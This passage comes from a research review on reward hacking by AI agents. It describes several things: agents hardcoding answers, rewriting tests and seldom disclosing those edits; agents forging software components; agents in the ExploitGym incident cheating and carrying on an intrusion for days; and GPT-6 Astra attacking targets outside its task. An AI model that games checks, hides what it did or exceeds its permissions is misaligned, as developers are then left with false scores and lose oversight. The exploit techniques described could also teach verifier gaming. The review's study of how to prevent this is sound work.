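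These results support weak-to-strong hardening, in which a weaker model repairs verifiers that stronger models will face. But Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that Luna could solve with the reference solution available as a hint. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks that the weaker model can't solve even with that hint, and developers will want many such tasks for training stronger models.

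### Why some patched benchmarks failed again

Wang and colleagues tested repairs to the ten benchmarks they had audited with BenchJack. A coding agent patched each benchmark once, and the original exploit's success rate dropped to near zero in almost every case. When BenchJack then audited the patched versions, it often found new exploits. Only four of the ten patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

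Wang and colleagues blame the design of the benchmarks, because patching individual exploits doesn't fix poor isolation between the agent and the verifier. Zeng and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since Terminal-Bench became much harder to exploit after its verifier moved to a separate container.

The patches held on four benchmarks: AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena (web browsing), and OSWorld (desktop computer use). Wang and colleagues put them through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

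They selected these benchmarks after seeing that the first patches had worked, so the result doesn't show that three rounds would be enough elsewhere. Design also doesn't fully explain the pattern. SWE-bench Pro's main flaws were poor isolation and reliance on results the agent could alter. FrontierSWE, another coding benchmark, had the same two flaws but was not among the four.

Leaked answers cause a similar problem. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the protected information from the route an agent takes to reach it. In one repair case, a patch stopped the recorded exploit but left the same information available by another route. Luo, Luu and colleagues now replay the old exploit, run fresh agents on the patched task, and examine any new passes. No agent reached the protected information after the final patches, but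 this evidence comes from just three cases.

Blocking every route can also take away legitimate help. CAISI sees no single solution that suits every evaluation. It decided to run coding evaluations offline but let agents in cybersecurity evaluations install software and visit approved websites.

### Repair tests written by models

New tests meant to fix a lax coding task can reject correct solutions. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed, so adding them would have made the verifier reject a correct solution. Some of these tests contained simple programming errors, and at least one checked for the opposite of the behavior described in the function's documentation.

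Running each new test on the reference removes such mistakes, but the test also has to run on the exploit, because it can pass on the reference and still not block the exploit. In the experiment without the reference check, a judge model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. With the check, execution confirmed two. The difference is a poor measure of how much the check helps, because a fault in Rajan's software aimed most of those tests at the wrong versions of the exploits.

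Rajan later got much better results with an improved procedure. It produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data and for all nine in Nvidia's, where a working test is one that passes on the reference and fails on the wrong fix. Models can evidently write useful repairs if the bad ones are filtered out by running them.

A test that blocks one wrong patch may catch others, but it does not secure the whole task. Rajan ran new tests for eight DeepSWE tasks on all 437 passing patches from the public leaderboard. The tests rejected 31, including 12 that models had already judged wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, so they could also be wrong, or they could be valid solutions that the new tests reject unfairly.

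### What 404 hours of human work achieved

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger human effort. Two automated audits flagged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and 23 software engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, or about two hours per flagged task. Across this and other rounds of repair, the project changed 391 tasks and discarded 89. When an engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference had to solve the task from the new text alone.

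The new version also blocks exploits outside the tests. During the repairs, the team found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. The harness now cuts off general internet access while the agent works, then grades the agent's patch in a clean container. Grading in a clean container exposed several agents that had forged missing software components outside their patches, because their work passed in their own workspaces but failed in the container. A clean container can't detect a forgery inside the patch itself, so Dan and colleagues check for that separately.

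Even so, Rajan's attacker could hack at least 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. In one task, the agent had to write a program that rewrites database queries, but it submitted a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another, its security option rejected only the two dangerous inputs in the tests.

These hacks exploit lax tests, but most of the repairs dealt with honest solutions that the tests rejected unfairly or with faults in the grading software. The engineers did not write new tests. Of the 34 tasks that Dan and colleagues classed as having insufficient tests, they repaired one and discarded the rest. The evidence supports their claim that the benchmark is cleaner and better protected against copying and tampering, but it gives much less reason to think that the tests are hard to game. Rajan did not attack the old version in the same way, so the change in the hackable share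 has not been measured.

### Cost, adoption and upkeep

The automated loop is cheap by comparison. Zeng and colleagues estimate that it cost $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some of the judging and reviewing. Zhong and colleagues spent about $5,000 on model use for all their experiments, including the test attacks.

Zeng and colleagues report that the official Terminal-Bench repository has adopted an earlier version of the loop to look for exploits in its tasks. Terminal-Bench's *harbor index* describes a related process in which 100 tasks from many benchmarks went through repeated automated audits and fixes by reviewers. Luo and colleagues report that AI developers do similar work on training environments. The team behind the model MiMo-V2.6 has an agent search them for leaks, and DeepSeek restricts the files and network connections its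 agents can use.

Benchmarks also need repairs after release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated audits and exploit testing before release, but within months users had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Of the 28 tasks repaired in version 2.1, 57% had instructions that didn't match the tests, and 43% had been affected by changes to outside software or websites. Such changes can break a verifier that was sound at release, even if no one attacks it.

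Buchanan and colleagues used agents to find faults in a benchmark and draft repairs, then ran the reference solutions and had maintainers approve the changes. The repairs raised some agents' scores by more than 10 percentage points, mostly by letting honest work pass. Some lax tests remained. Rajan found four wrong solutions that had passed two of the benchmark's tasks, and version 2.1 fixes neither task.

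A later release, Terminal-Bench 4.1, looks harder to exploit. Rajan attacked it with the same model used on SWE-bench Pro V2, and the model hacked only two of 62 tasks, both after reading the verifier. Nobody has measured how much of this resistance is due to the hacker-fixer loop. The model had only two attempts per task, one without seeing the tests and one with them, so more attempts would probably turn up more exploits.

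### Would repaired verifiers help in training?

The evidence suggests that automated repair can greatly reduce successful blind attacks, including attacks by models stronger than the one making the repairs, but it doesn't show that the repaired verifiers are unexploitable. Flaws that only a verifier-aware attacker finds today still matter because a stronger model may find them blind.

The blind success rates don't predict how often a model in training would learn to exploit a repaired task. Unlike a model in training, the blind attackers in these studies could not learn from their scores, but they were told to cheat, which a model in training normally is not.

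Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of their repairs on training to future work. Rajan cites two related results. Arctic-SWE's developers strengthened the tests in several training sets and reported gains, while a preregistered experiment on a set of programming problems found that leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. Both results concern how well the trained models perform, so they don't show whether better tests would make the models less inclined to cheat.

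## Will an agent report a flaw instead of using it?

Audits find only the flaws someone looks for. Agents doing ordinary work run into others and could report them with little extra work. In an August 2026 experiment by Gomez, agents with a reporting tool and a written policy against reward hacking cheated less than a quarter as often as agents with neither. But they often worked out what was wrong with a task and didn't use the tool to report it.

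### Nine problems with faulty tests

Gomez's nine faulty tasks are hard programming problems from EvilGenie. In most of them, the verifier accepts only one answer although the problem allows several.

An agent can solve one of the problems and still fail, because the verifier accepts only its stored answers. The problem gives a number N and asks for two numbers, A and M, such that A to the power N leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by M, and no smaller power does. For N = 3, A = 2 and M = 7 are valid, because 2, 4 and 8 leave remainders of 2, 4 and 1. A = 4 and M = 9 are also valid, because 4, 16 and 64 leave remainders of 4, 7 and 1, but the verifier rejects them. Another stored answer contains 20250126, the date of the contest that the problem came from, so no general method would produce it. In 31 of 40 runs without the tool or the policy, agents hardcoded an answer or changed the tests.

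The eight models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Moonshot. Each attempted every problem five times under each condition, so each condition had 45 runs per model and 360 in total. The four main conditions gave agents the reporting tool, the policy, both or neither.

The tool had fields for the type of issue, an assessment of the problem, what the agent had tried, and what a reviewer should do. It returned an automatic receipt saying the report was queued for human review. The agent could still submit a solution afterwards. The prompt described reporting as normal and "always preferable to gaming the tests".

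The policy was a file in the agent's workspace that defined reward hacking and listed prohibited acts, including hardcoding and editing tests. Agents with only the policy were prompted not to complete a task if doing so would break it. Agents with both measures were prompted to report such a conflict and were told that reporting did not count as failing. In a fifth condition, agents had neither measure, only a short instruction in the prompt to avoid reward hacking.

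### What reduced the hacking

| Condition | Runs counted as hacks | Hacks, leaving out test edits with a correct solution | Runs with a report | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 (23.6%) | 55 (15.3%) | No tool | 50.6% |
| Prompt instruction only | 61 (16.9%) | 28 (7.8%) | No tool | 50.3% |
| Tool only | 54 (15.0%) | 38 (10.6%) | 59 (16.4%) | 53.6% |
| Policy only | 35 (9.7%) | 17 (4.7%) | No tool | 53.1% |
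| Tool and policy | 19 (5.3%) | 13 (3.6%) | 95 (26.4%) | 52.5% |

By Gomez's count, the tool and policy together cut hacking by 78%. With both in place, every model had its lowest hacking rate, and six of the eight did not hack at all. Some models did equally well with fewer measures.

The second column of figures matters because Gomez's broad definition of a hack includes many runs with correct solutions. Across the four main conditions, agents edited the tests in 95 runs, and the solution was correct in 70 of them. In those 70, the agent had written a valid program, seen the verifier reject it, and changed the tests. This is still a serious breach of the rules, because an agent that rewrites its own tests when it is right may also do so when it is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in ten runs, and the altered tests passed an incorrect answer.

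Excluding the edits with correct solutions makes the tool look less important for preventing hacks. The policy alone then leaves 17 hacks, and the policy and tool together leave 13, a difference that could easily be chance. The prompt instruction also does better than the tool alone. With or without those edits, the policy reduced hacking more than the tool did, and the tool's clearest contribution was the reports.

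The reduction came with no visible drop in correct solutions. Their share was 1.9 percentage points higher with both measures than with neither, but the confidence interval runs from 5.4 points lower to 9.2 points higher, so a modest loss is still possible. Agents could also report a flaw and still solve the problem. With both measures in place, Gemini 3.1 Pro filed 24 reports, and in ten of those runs it also submitted a correct solution.

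### Did reporting replace hacking?

Gomez argues that the tool leads agents to report a fault instead of exploiting it, because 152 of the 154 runs with a report contained no hack. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since most runs without a report also contained no hack.

With both measures in place, six models never hacked and Gemini 3.5 Flash never reported. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did both, reporting in 24 of its 45 runs and hacking in 11, but never in the same run. If reporting and hacking were unrelated, about six runs would have contained both (24 × 11 / 45). This is some evidence that reporting took the place of hacking, but in this condition it comes from a single model.

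Four of the six models that stopped hacking had already stopped with the policy alone, without a reporting tool. The results for GPT-5.3 Codex and Grok 4.5 fit the redirection argument better. With the policy alone, they hacked in three and four runs respectively. With the tool added, they hacked in none and reported in 16 and 19. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with some agents needing an alternative as well as a prohibition.

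### How good were the reports?

GPT-4o judged each report against a list of the known faults, and 153 of 154 named the right fault. About 93% of those also explained what correct behaviour would be. In one report on the problem with A and M, Claude Fable 5 showed by direct calculation that both its own pairs and the stored ones were valid. It recommended a verifier that checks the mathematical property instead of comparing text.

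Gomez also measured how much the reports added to monitoring, in which GPT-4o read each agent's visible reasoning and code comments for concerns about the tests. In the 720 runs where agents had the tool, monitoring alone identified the real fault in 275 (38.2%), and adding the reports raised this to 348 (48.3%). The concerns picked up by monitoring matched the real fault 85.8% of the time, compared with 99.4% for reports.

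Reports may be most useful for models whose written reasoning reveals little. Monitoring identified the fault in only 23 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 225 runs, but Sol correctly reported it in 28 of the 90 runs where it had the reporting tool. For Fable 5, monitoring identified the fault in 176 of 225 runs, and the model reported it in 13 of 90.

The experiment does not show how often agents report faults that don't exist, because all nine problems behind the accuracy figure were faulty. Gomez also had nine sound problems, but ran them only without the tool or the policy. Agents may sometimes report nonexistent faults, since an appendix describes some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports as being about problems with no known fault. That description is hard to reconcile with the model's perfect accuracy score.

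When most tasks are sound, even a low rate of false reports could give a developer more false reports than correct ones. For example, if 50 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and agents report 26% of the faulty tasks and 2% of the sound ones, they would file 13 correct reports and 19 false ones.

### Agents that knew and said nothing

Agents in every condition could have used their submitted answers to describe a fault, without any special tool, but they rarely did. Monitoring picked up a concern about the tests in 797 of the 1,800 runs (44%), but agents mentioned one in their submitted answers in only 213 (12%). Many of those mentions came from runs with the tool, whose receipt invited agents to explain the issue in a comment.

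The tool only partly solved this. The agent correctly reported the real fault in 80 of the 275 runs where monitoring identified it, based on the published totals (275 + 153 − 348 = 80). In the other 195 runs (71%), the agent apparently understood the fault and had a tool for reporting it, but did not file a correct report.

The instructions may explain some of that silence. In the tool-only condition, the prompt told agents to report if they could not produce a correct solution. If the verifier wrongly rejected a correct solution, the agent might reasonably conclude that this instruction did not apply. Agents might have reported more often if the prompt had asked them to report any suspected fault, whether or not they had solved the problem.

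Agents were even less likely to disclose that they had changed the tests. They mentioned the change in their submitted answers in three of the 95 runs where they made one. When the edit came with a correct solution, they disclosed it in two of 70 runs. In a wider set of 103 such runs, which included other models and conditions, monitoring detected a concern about the tests in 68. Those agents had often noticed the problem and worked around it, so the developer got a passing score and a verifier that was still faulty.

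### How far the result carries

Nine problems is a very small sample. The share of baseline runs with a hack ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another, and the problem with A and M accounted for 31 of the 85 baseline hacks. In the main analysis, which allows for differences between models and between problems, Gomez estimates that the two measures together reduced the odds of a hack about ninefold. A more cautious analysis gives a reduction by a factor of 5.6, with a confidence interval from 2.1 to 14.6. The measures very likely have some effect on problems like these, but its size is uncertain.

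Gomez also chose the eight models by screening 14 and keeping those that hacked in at least 8% of baseline runs. Including the other six would lower the baseline rate from 23.6% to about 15%. This selection makes sense in a study of how to reduce hacking, but it means 23.6% is not a typical rate even for this kind of problem.

The design can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the advice that came with it. Agents with the tool were also told to prefer reporting to cheating, and the instructions changed again when Gomez added the policy. A version with a neutral description of the tool would show how much the tool matters by itself.

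All 19 hacks that remained with both measures came from the two Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 55.6% to 24.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 24.4% to 17.8%, although it rose with either measure alone, doubling to 48.9% with just the prompt instruction. Google's training may have made these models harder to redirect, but the cause may also be a setting Gomez had to use for both, which withheld their earlier reasoning from them at later steps. The three OpenAI models had no text-editing tool, which may partly explain why they made only one of the 95 test edits.

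A more basic limit is that the list of known faults covered verifiers that reject valid answers, not the readable answers and editable test files that let agents cheat. The experiment therefore does not show whether agents would also report loopholes that benefit them. Each agent also worked alone and so had nothing to gain from a false report, whereas competing agents might use reports against one another.

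In an earlier study by Gomez, ten models faced a scenario in which they could resort to blackmail, and a reporting channel cut the rate of harmful actions from 38.7% to 1.2%. This makes it less likely that the effect is limited to programming problems, although the models in that scenario had a conflict to escape rather than a convenient loophole to give up.

### Confessing afterwards, or stopping

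OpenAI's confessions method, published in December 2025, also gives a model a dedicated place to be honest. As Gomez describes it, the method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to admit misconduct afterward. An escalation channel needs no training, and the agent can use it while still deciding what to do. An escalation report describes what is wrong with the task, which someone repairing a verifier needs to know, while a confession describes what the model did and may warn a developer not to trust a score.

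An agent can also simply stop. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026), which Gomez summarises, tested 13 models on tasks that could not be resolved. Most models recognised less than half the time, on average, that they should stop, and they stopped as soon as the evidence justified it even less often.

Agents could solve Gomez's problems, even if the verifier would not accept the solution, so stopping would have thrown away good work. Stopping is the right choice on an impossible task, but the developer learns little unless the agent also explains why it stopped.

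### OpenAI's plan to reward safe stopping

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) named difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one cause of the attack on Hugging Face the month before. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark where they must exploit software to retrieve a flag. They rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

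Many of the agents also misunderstood the scorer. They had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but believed that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They therefore continued the intrusion for days, which did not improve their scores because OpenAI's version made no such check. Gomez suggests that if the agents had reported this belief, a person could have corrected it. That may be optimistic, because an honest report would also have required an agent to admit that it had cheated to get the flag, which is harder than complaining about an unfair test.

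OpenAI plans to make wider use of graders that assess how a model carried out a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when necessary. They change what training rewards, which a reporting tool alone does not do.

Checking whether a reported flaw is real is hard because the grader needs some way to tell a broken task from a difficult one. Developers don't always know which of their tasks are broken. According to thezvi's *What Happened*, OpenAI accidentally trained models on impossible tasks at least twice, starting on 8 May 2026.

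### Early results from GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test that OpenAI built after the incident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol and also 0% for Astra.

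The 1.3% means that at least some of these very hard problems were solvable, so an agent trained to stop whenever a task looks impossible would miss them.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding safe stopping. OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across other tasks when training Astra, and did not build training environments to target this test. It also cautions that two planted services provide limited evidence about other situations. Astra's reasoning on the test often included the possibility that the task was intentionally impossible, so suspicion that it was being tested may have influenced its behaviour.

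The test measured whether Astra stayed within its task, not whether it reported anything. Another result in the system card is closer to a measure of reporting. OpenAI asked models questions that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final answer acknowledged this. Sol failed to acknowledge it ten times as often as Astra at maximum effort. But admitting that a tool is missing is a simple form of disclosure, and an agent loses less by doing so than by giving up a score.

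The system card also covers AISI's simulated security tests, where the results were less encouraging. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet access was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often asked for permission before acting (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), including cases where its reasoning showed that it knew they were automated. Gomez's tool also replied automatically, but it told agents that no further attempts were needed. An agent that asks a question and gets no real answer doesn't have that guidance, so a developer who offers a reporting channel should probably make clear that the agent should stop until a person replies.

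## How could agents be rewarded for reporting flaws?

The agents in Gomez's experiment gained nothing by reporting a faulty test. In reinforcement learning, developers could give an accurate report a higher score than a pass. Several people have proposed ways to do this, but their proposals are almost entirely untested. There is much more evidence about paying people to report security flaws. It suggests that larger rewards can attract more of the most valuable reports, but that checking reports can overwhelm whoever receives them.

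### How bounties for people work

In a bug bounty, a company or software project pays outsiders who privately report security flaws. Google runs several of these programmes and in 2023 paid 632 people from 68 countries. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google handles the reports.

Google publishes a table of maximum rewards for reported flaws. The maximum depends on the type of flaw and its tier, a rough measure of how much harm a flaw in that part of Google's systems could do. Security engineers assess the report's quality and the flaw's severity and impact. Reviewers then set the payment, applying bonuses or penalties for factors such as the report's quality and how easily someone could exploit the flaw.

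Most reports do not lead to a bug that a product team has to deal with. Google links bugs as duplicates when they have the same underlying cause. Counting reports would therefore greatly overstate the number of flaws found, so Wang, Banchio and colleagues counted only distinct bugs that reviewers had classed as vulnerabilities.

### What happened when Google paid more

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues compared the following six months with the period from January 2023. The last column of the table shows the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment.

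| Flaws reported | Per month before | Per month after | Change in number | Change in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 |

An elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the average payment was associated with about 21% more flaws. The elasticity was much higher for exceptional reports, although its confidence interval is wide, from 0.36 to 5.39.

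For flaws in the top tier, the elasticity was 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. This large elasticity applies to a very small base. The published shares imply a rise from roughly one such flaw every three months to just over three a month.

The higher rewards may not have caused all of this. A statistical test for a sudden change in July 2024 found an increase of about 2.3 top-tier flaws a month. For all flaws together, the estimate was 10 more a month, but the uncertainty interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more. When the researchers left out flaws in Google's cloud products, the total no longer rose, but top-tier flaws and exceptional reports still did. They found no significant change for any type of flaw in two Google programmes that kept their rewards the same. They still caution that outside events could have affected the results.

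The higher rewards did not attract more newcomers each month, but a few of those who joined were unusually productive. People who had already taken part also found more of the high-value flaws. Wang, Banchio and colleagues suggest that some participants are professionals who choose where to look partly according to the pay, and that others come across flaws while using a product. They think paying this second group more has little effect once the reward is enough to make writing a report worthwhile.

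An agent that notices a faulty test during its own task is like someone who finds a flaw by chance, while an agent auditing a benchmark is more like a professional. If the comparison holds, the size of the reward should matter more for auditing than for getting agents to mention flaws they have already noticed. But people weigh a payment against their time, while a reward in training changes the model itself, so the Google figures can't predict how much a model's reporting would increase.

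### What checking cost curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its bounty started in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

For years the programme worked well even though most reports were wrong. Of the first 477 reports, about 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% ordinary bugs and 65% neither, but the security team could dismiss most of the bad ones within minutes. In 2025, the share of confirmed vulnerabilities fell below 5%, as people submitted many more reports that AI had written or misled them into writing. These reports were long and plausible, and Stenberg had already observed that such reports take the longest to disprove.

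He estimated that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. The low end is 1.5 hours of work per report. At that rate, finding one real vulnerability would take about 10 hours when 15% of reports are valid and 30 hours when 5% are. In later years the rewards cost the project nothing, because an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid them. But the programme still took up the curl team's time, and some members had only about three hours a week to give.

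Stenberg tried several ways of discouraging bad reports. According to the Linux news site LWN, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans and the reputation penalties on the bounty platform HackerOne were ineffective because users could open new accounts. Publicly shaming people helped, but not enough. Stenberg rejected an entry fee because it would be a burden to administer and would deter some people with real findings. He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

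By April, according to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), poor AI-written reports were no longer a problem, and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%. Stenberg suspects that the bounty money was a large part of the earlier problem, but other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Node, had not seen a similar surge in reports. Developers of more than two dozen projects also told him that they were seeing the same recent trend as curl, so better AI tools probably explain much of the recovery.

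Better reports did not reduce the workload. curl was receiving them at about twice the 2025 rate, and many were detailed duplicates. In a later post, *The pressure*, Stenberg says that more than one report arrives a day, that most are of high quality, and that he spends almost all his time on them. He also worries about his colleagues' health. A valid report takes more work than an obviously bad one because someone has to check the claim, write a fix and write an advisory.

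Other programmes have had similar trouble. The Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions, which SecurityWeek attributes to an influx of AI-assisted research. On 1 October 2026, Google's bounty for open-source software stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the "vast majority" of the growing number of automated submissions were not valid. Google's programme was one of the two whose rewards had stayed the same in the 2024 study, so higher payments did not cause the increase in invalid reports.

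One response is to ask for evidence that software can check. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google now prefers concise reports containing a reproducer, a program or input that triggers the bug. Stenberg says proposed changes to curl's code waste much less of the team's time than security reports do, because around 200 automated jobs test each change before a person has to look at it.

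Careful machine-written reports can be useful. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg's team reviewed 45 issues reported by a scanning tool and confirmed five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A bounty that paid only for vulnerabilities would have rewarded 11% of the reports, although 91% identified something to fix. Developers who reward models for reporting flaws would also have to decide which kinds of flaws qualify.

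### Programmes for flaws in AI systems

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for outsiders to report flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Those policies usually accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. They rarely accepted reports of hallucinations or of jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules.

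Some of the largest companies offer bounties. According to SecurityWeek headlines, Google's pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws, and OpenAI's covers abuse and safety risks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and many did not ask for details that developers need, such as the exact version of the model. Someone who finds a flaw affecting several companies often has to report it to each one separately.

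These programmes cover products that outsiders can use. Outsiders normally can't see the verifiers in a company's private training environments, so a public bounty would not uncover flaws in them. The models being trained encounter those flaws, which is one reason to consider rewarding them for reporting the flaws.

Palisade tried a different kind of bounty in August and September 2025, paying people for examples of agents misbehaving. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade received 295 submissions and awarded nine prizes totaling $3,750: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250.

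Each submission had to include a prompt and a self-contained environment in which Palisade could run an agent based on o3. A judge model then searched the logs for genuine misbehaviour, and people analysed the examples before awarding prizes. Because submissions were packaged in a standard way, Palisade could rerun every case, which curl's team could not do with a long written argument.

Only 3% of submissions won, but Palisade wanted examples that were new, easy to explain and likely to attract public attention, so a genuine case could lose because it was dull or familiar. Someone repairing verifiers would want the dull cases too. Contributors could also keep revising their prompts until an agent misbehaved, so the results do not show how often agents misbehave on their own.

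### Proposals to reward models in training

The public proposals differ in when the model reports a flaw and in how much they rely on someone's judgement to check it.

| Proposal | What earns the reward | Who or what checks it | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay more for a report than for a pass | An accepted report that the task is hackable, worth about 110% of a pass | Several judge models, then a person | No |
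| Let the model reject its own score | An explanation of why the score is too high | An outside process, not specified in detail | No |
| Ask for exploits after the task | Instructions that let a weaker model score much higher | A run of the weaker model | No |
| Accept only provable breaches | Proof of access that the agent should not have | Simple software, with no judge model | No results reported |
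| Label exploits in a trial run | Using an exploit and labelling it, with an optional bonus if it is real | The developer | Briefly, in one environment |

The proposal for a 110% reward is the most detailed. During training, the model would have a tool for reporting that a task is hackable. It would have to explain the flaw and submit two nearly identical answers that both clearly deserve to fail, only one of which passes. In the sorting task, for example, neither program could sort, but one would contain the stored answers. The small difference between them would show exactly what the exploit was.

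If this demonstration failed, a second model, trained in reward hacking, would try to make the reported exploit work. A person would confirm every report that the judges accepted, and the developer would then repair or withdraw the task. The developer might also have to check whether earlier passes on the task were hacks. If too many were, it could go back to an earlier version of the model.

Another proposal would let the model reject its own score, which it would see after finishing the task but before training used it. If the score seemed undeserved, the model could withdraw its answer and submit a report instead. An accepted report would earn more than the original answer, and a rejected one would be penalised. If the model had set out to find a flaw, the reward would apply to the whole run. If it had found the flaw by accident, the reward would apply only to the report, because otherwise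 training would also make the model more likely to repeat the hack. This method would not catch the overly strict tests in Gomez's experiment, because they made the score too low.

A variation suggested in response is to ask the model about exploits after the task. This builds on OpenAI's confessions method. The reward for reporting would apply only to the part of the run after the question. To check a report, the developer would give the report's instructions to a weaker model and see whether it scored much higher on randomly selected tasks. The weaker model would also have to agree that the instructions described an exploit, since useful advice on doing the task properly would raise its score too.

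Provable breaches are the easiest to check. Simple software can confirm that an agent has displayed a secret file belonging to the evaluator or opened a network connection that should be blocked. According to the proposal, subtler flaws, such as a test with an unintended trivial solution, still need a judge. Software checks alone would therefore miss the hollow implementations that made up most of the hacks in the large blind audit.

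Only the labelled trial run has any reported test. Before the real training, the developer runs reinforcement learning with a prompt that asks the model to look for exploits, use them and label each one. The developer then searches for the labels, checks which exploits are real and fixes the flaws that allowed them. Once the model stops finding new exploits, the developer starts the real training with an ordinary prompt. The person who proposed this method says it worked in one environment but that they had barely tested it. In discussion, others doubted that a model would label behaviour it does not need to reason about, such as flattering a user.

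### Would training strengthen reporting?

A fair objection to these proposals is that announcing a bonus does not make a model pursue it, and training can't reinforce reports that the model never files. But agents with both a reporting tool and a policy filed reports in about a quarter of Gomez's runs, so some models would produce reports for training to reinforce.

A more serious problem is that a bonus for reporting does not by itself discourage exploits. If 62 of the 64 attempts in the earlier GRPO example fail, one uses an exploit and scores 1, and one reports it and scores 1.1, the average is about 0.03. In the simplified calculation, the report gets a credit of about +1.07 and the exploit about +0.97, so training strengthens both almost equally. Once most attempts either use the exploit or report it, and enough of them report it, the average rises above 1 and training starts to favour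 reporting over exploiting.

The 110% proposal deals with this by including some tasks with known flaws. If a model passes one of them, a judge or automated monitor checks whether it used the flaw, and the model is severely penalized if it did. Repairing the task as soon as someone confirms a report would also stop the exploit from earning more reward. Both measures depend on catching the exploit, either in the run that uses it or through a report from another attempt.

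### False reports

The proposals themselves mention the risk that models will learn to file false reports, and the incentive to do so is strongest on hard tasks. At a pass rate of 2%, about the lowest that some of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.02. When an accepted report earns 1.1, false reports match that average if judges accept 1.8% of them (0.02 / 1.1). Without a penalty for false reports, filing them could earn more than doing the work, even with a very accurate judge.

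Proposed responses to false reports include penalising repeated ones and including some tasks that developers are confident are secure, where any report is suspect. Developers have an advantage over curl's maintainers because a model in training can't avoid a penalty by opening a new account. But the penalties can't be too harsh, because penalising rejected reports teaches the model to keep quiet if the judges often reject accurate ones. The 110% proposal therefore leaves occasional mistakes unpunished and gives the model the same task again without the reporting tool.

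Judge models are the weak point because training a model to persuade a judge may teach it to exploit the judge's errors, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. A demonstration that software can rerun is harder to fake than an argument, so the paired answers and the test with a weaker model look more promising than a written report alone. Google's request for reproducers follows the same logic.

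Human review would be safer but slow. One critic notes that training runs many attempts at once, so pausing for a person to check every report could repeatedly halt progress. Many attempts at the same task may also report the same flaw, and someone would have to group the duplicates, as Google's engineers do. Supporters expect reports to become rare as developers fix the flaws. The curl project gives some reason to doubt this, because better tools kept finding new vulnerabilities in it even after decades of fixes.

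### Hoarding, planted flaws and neglected work

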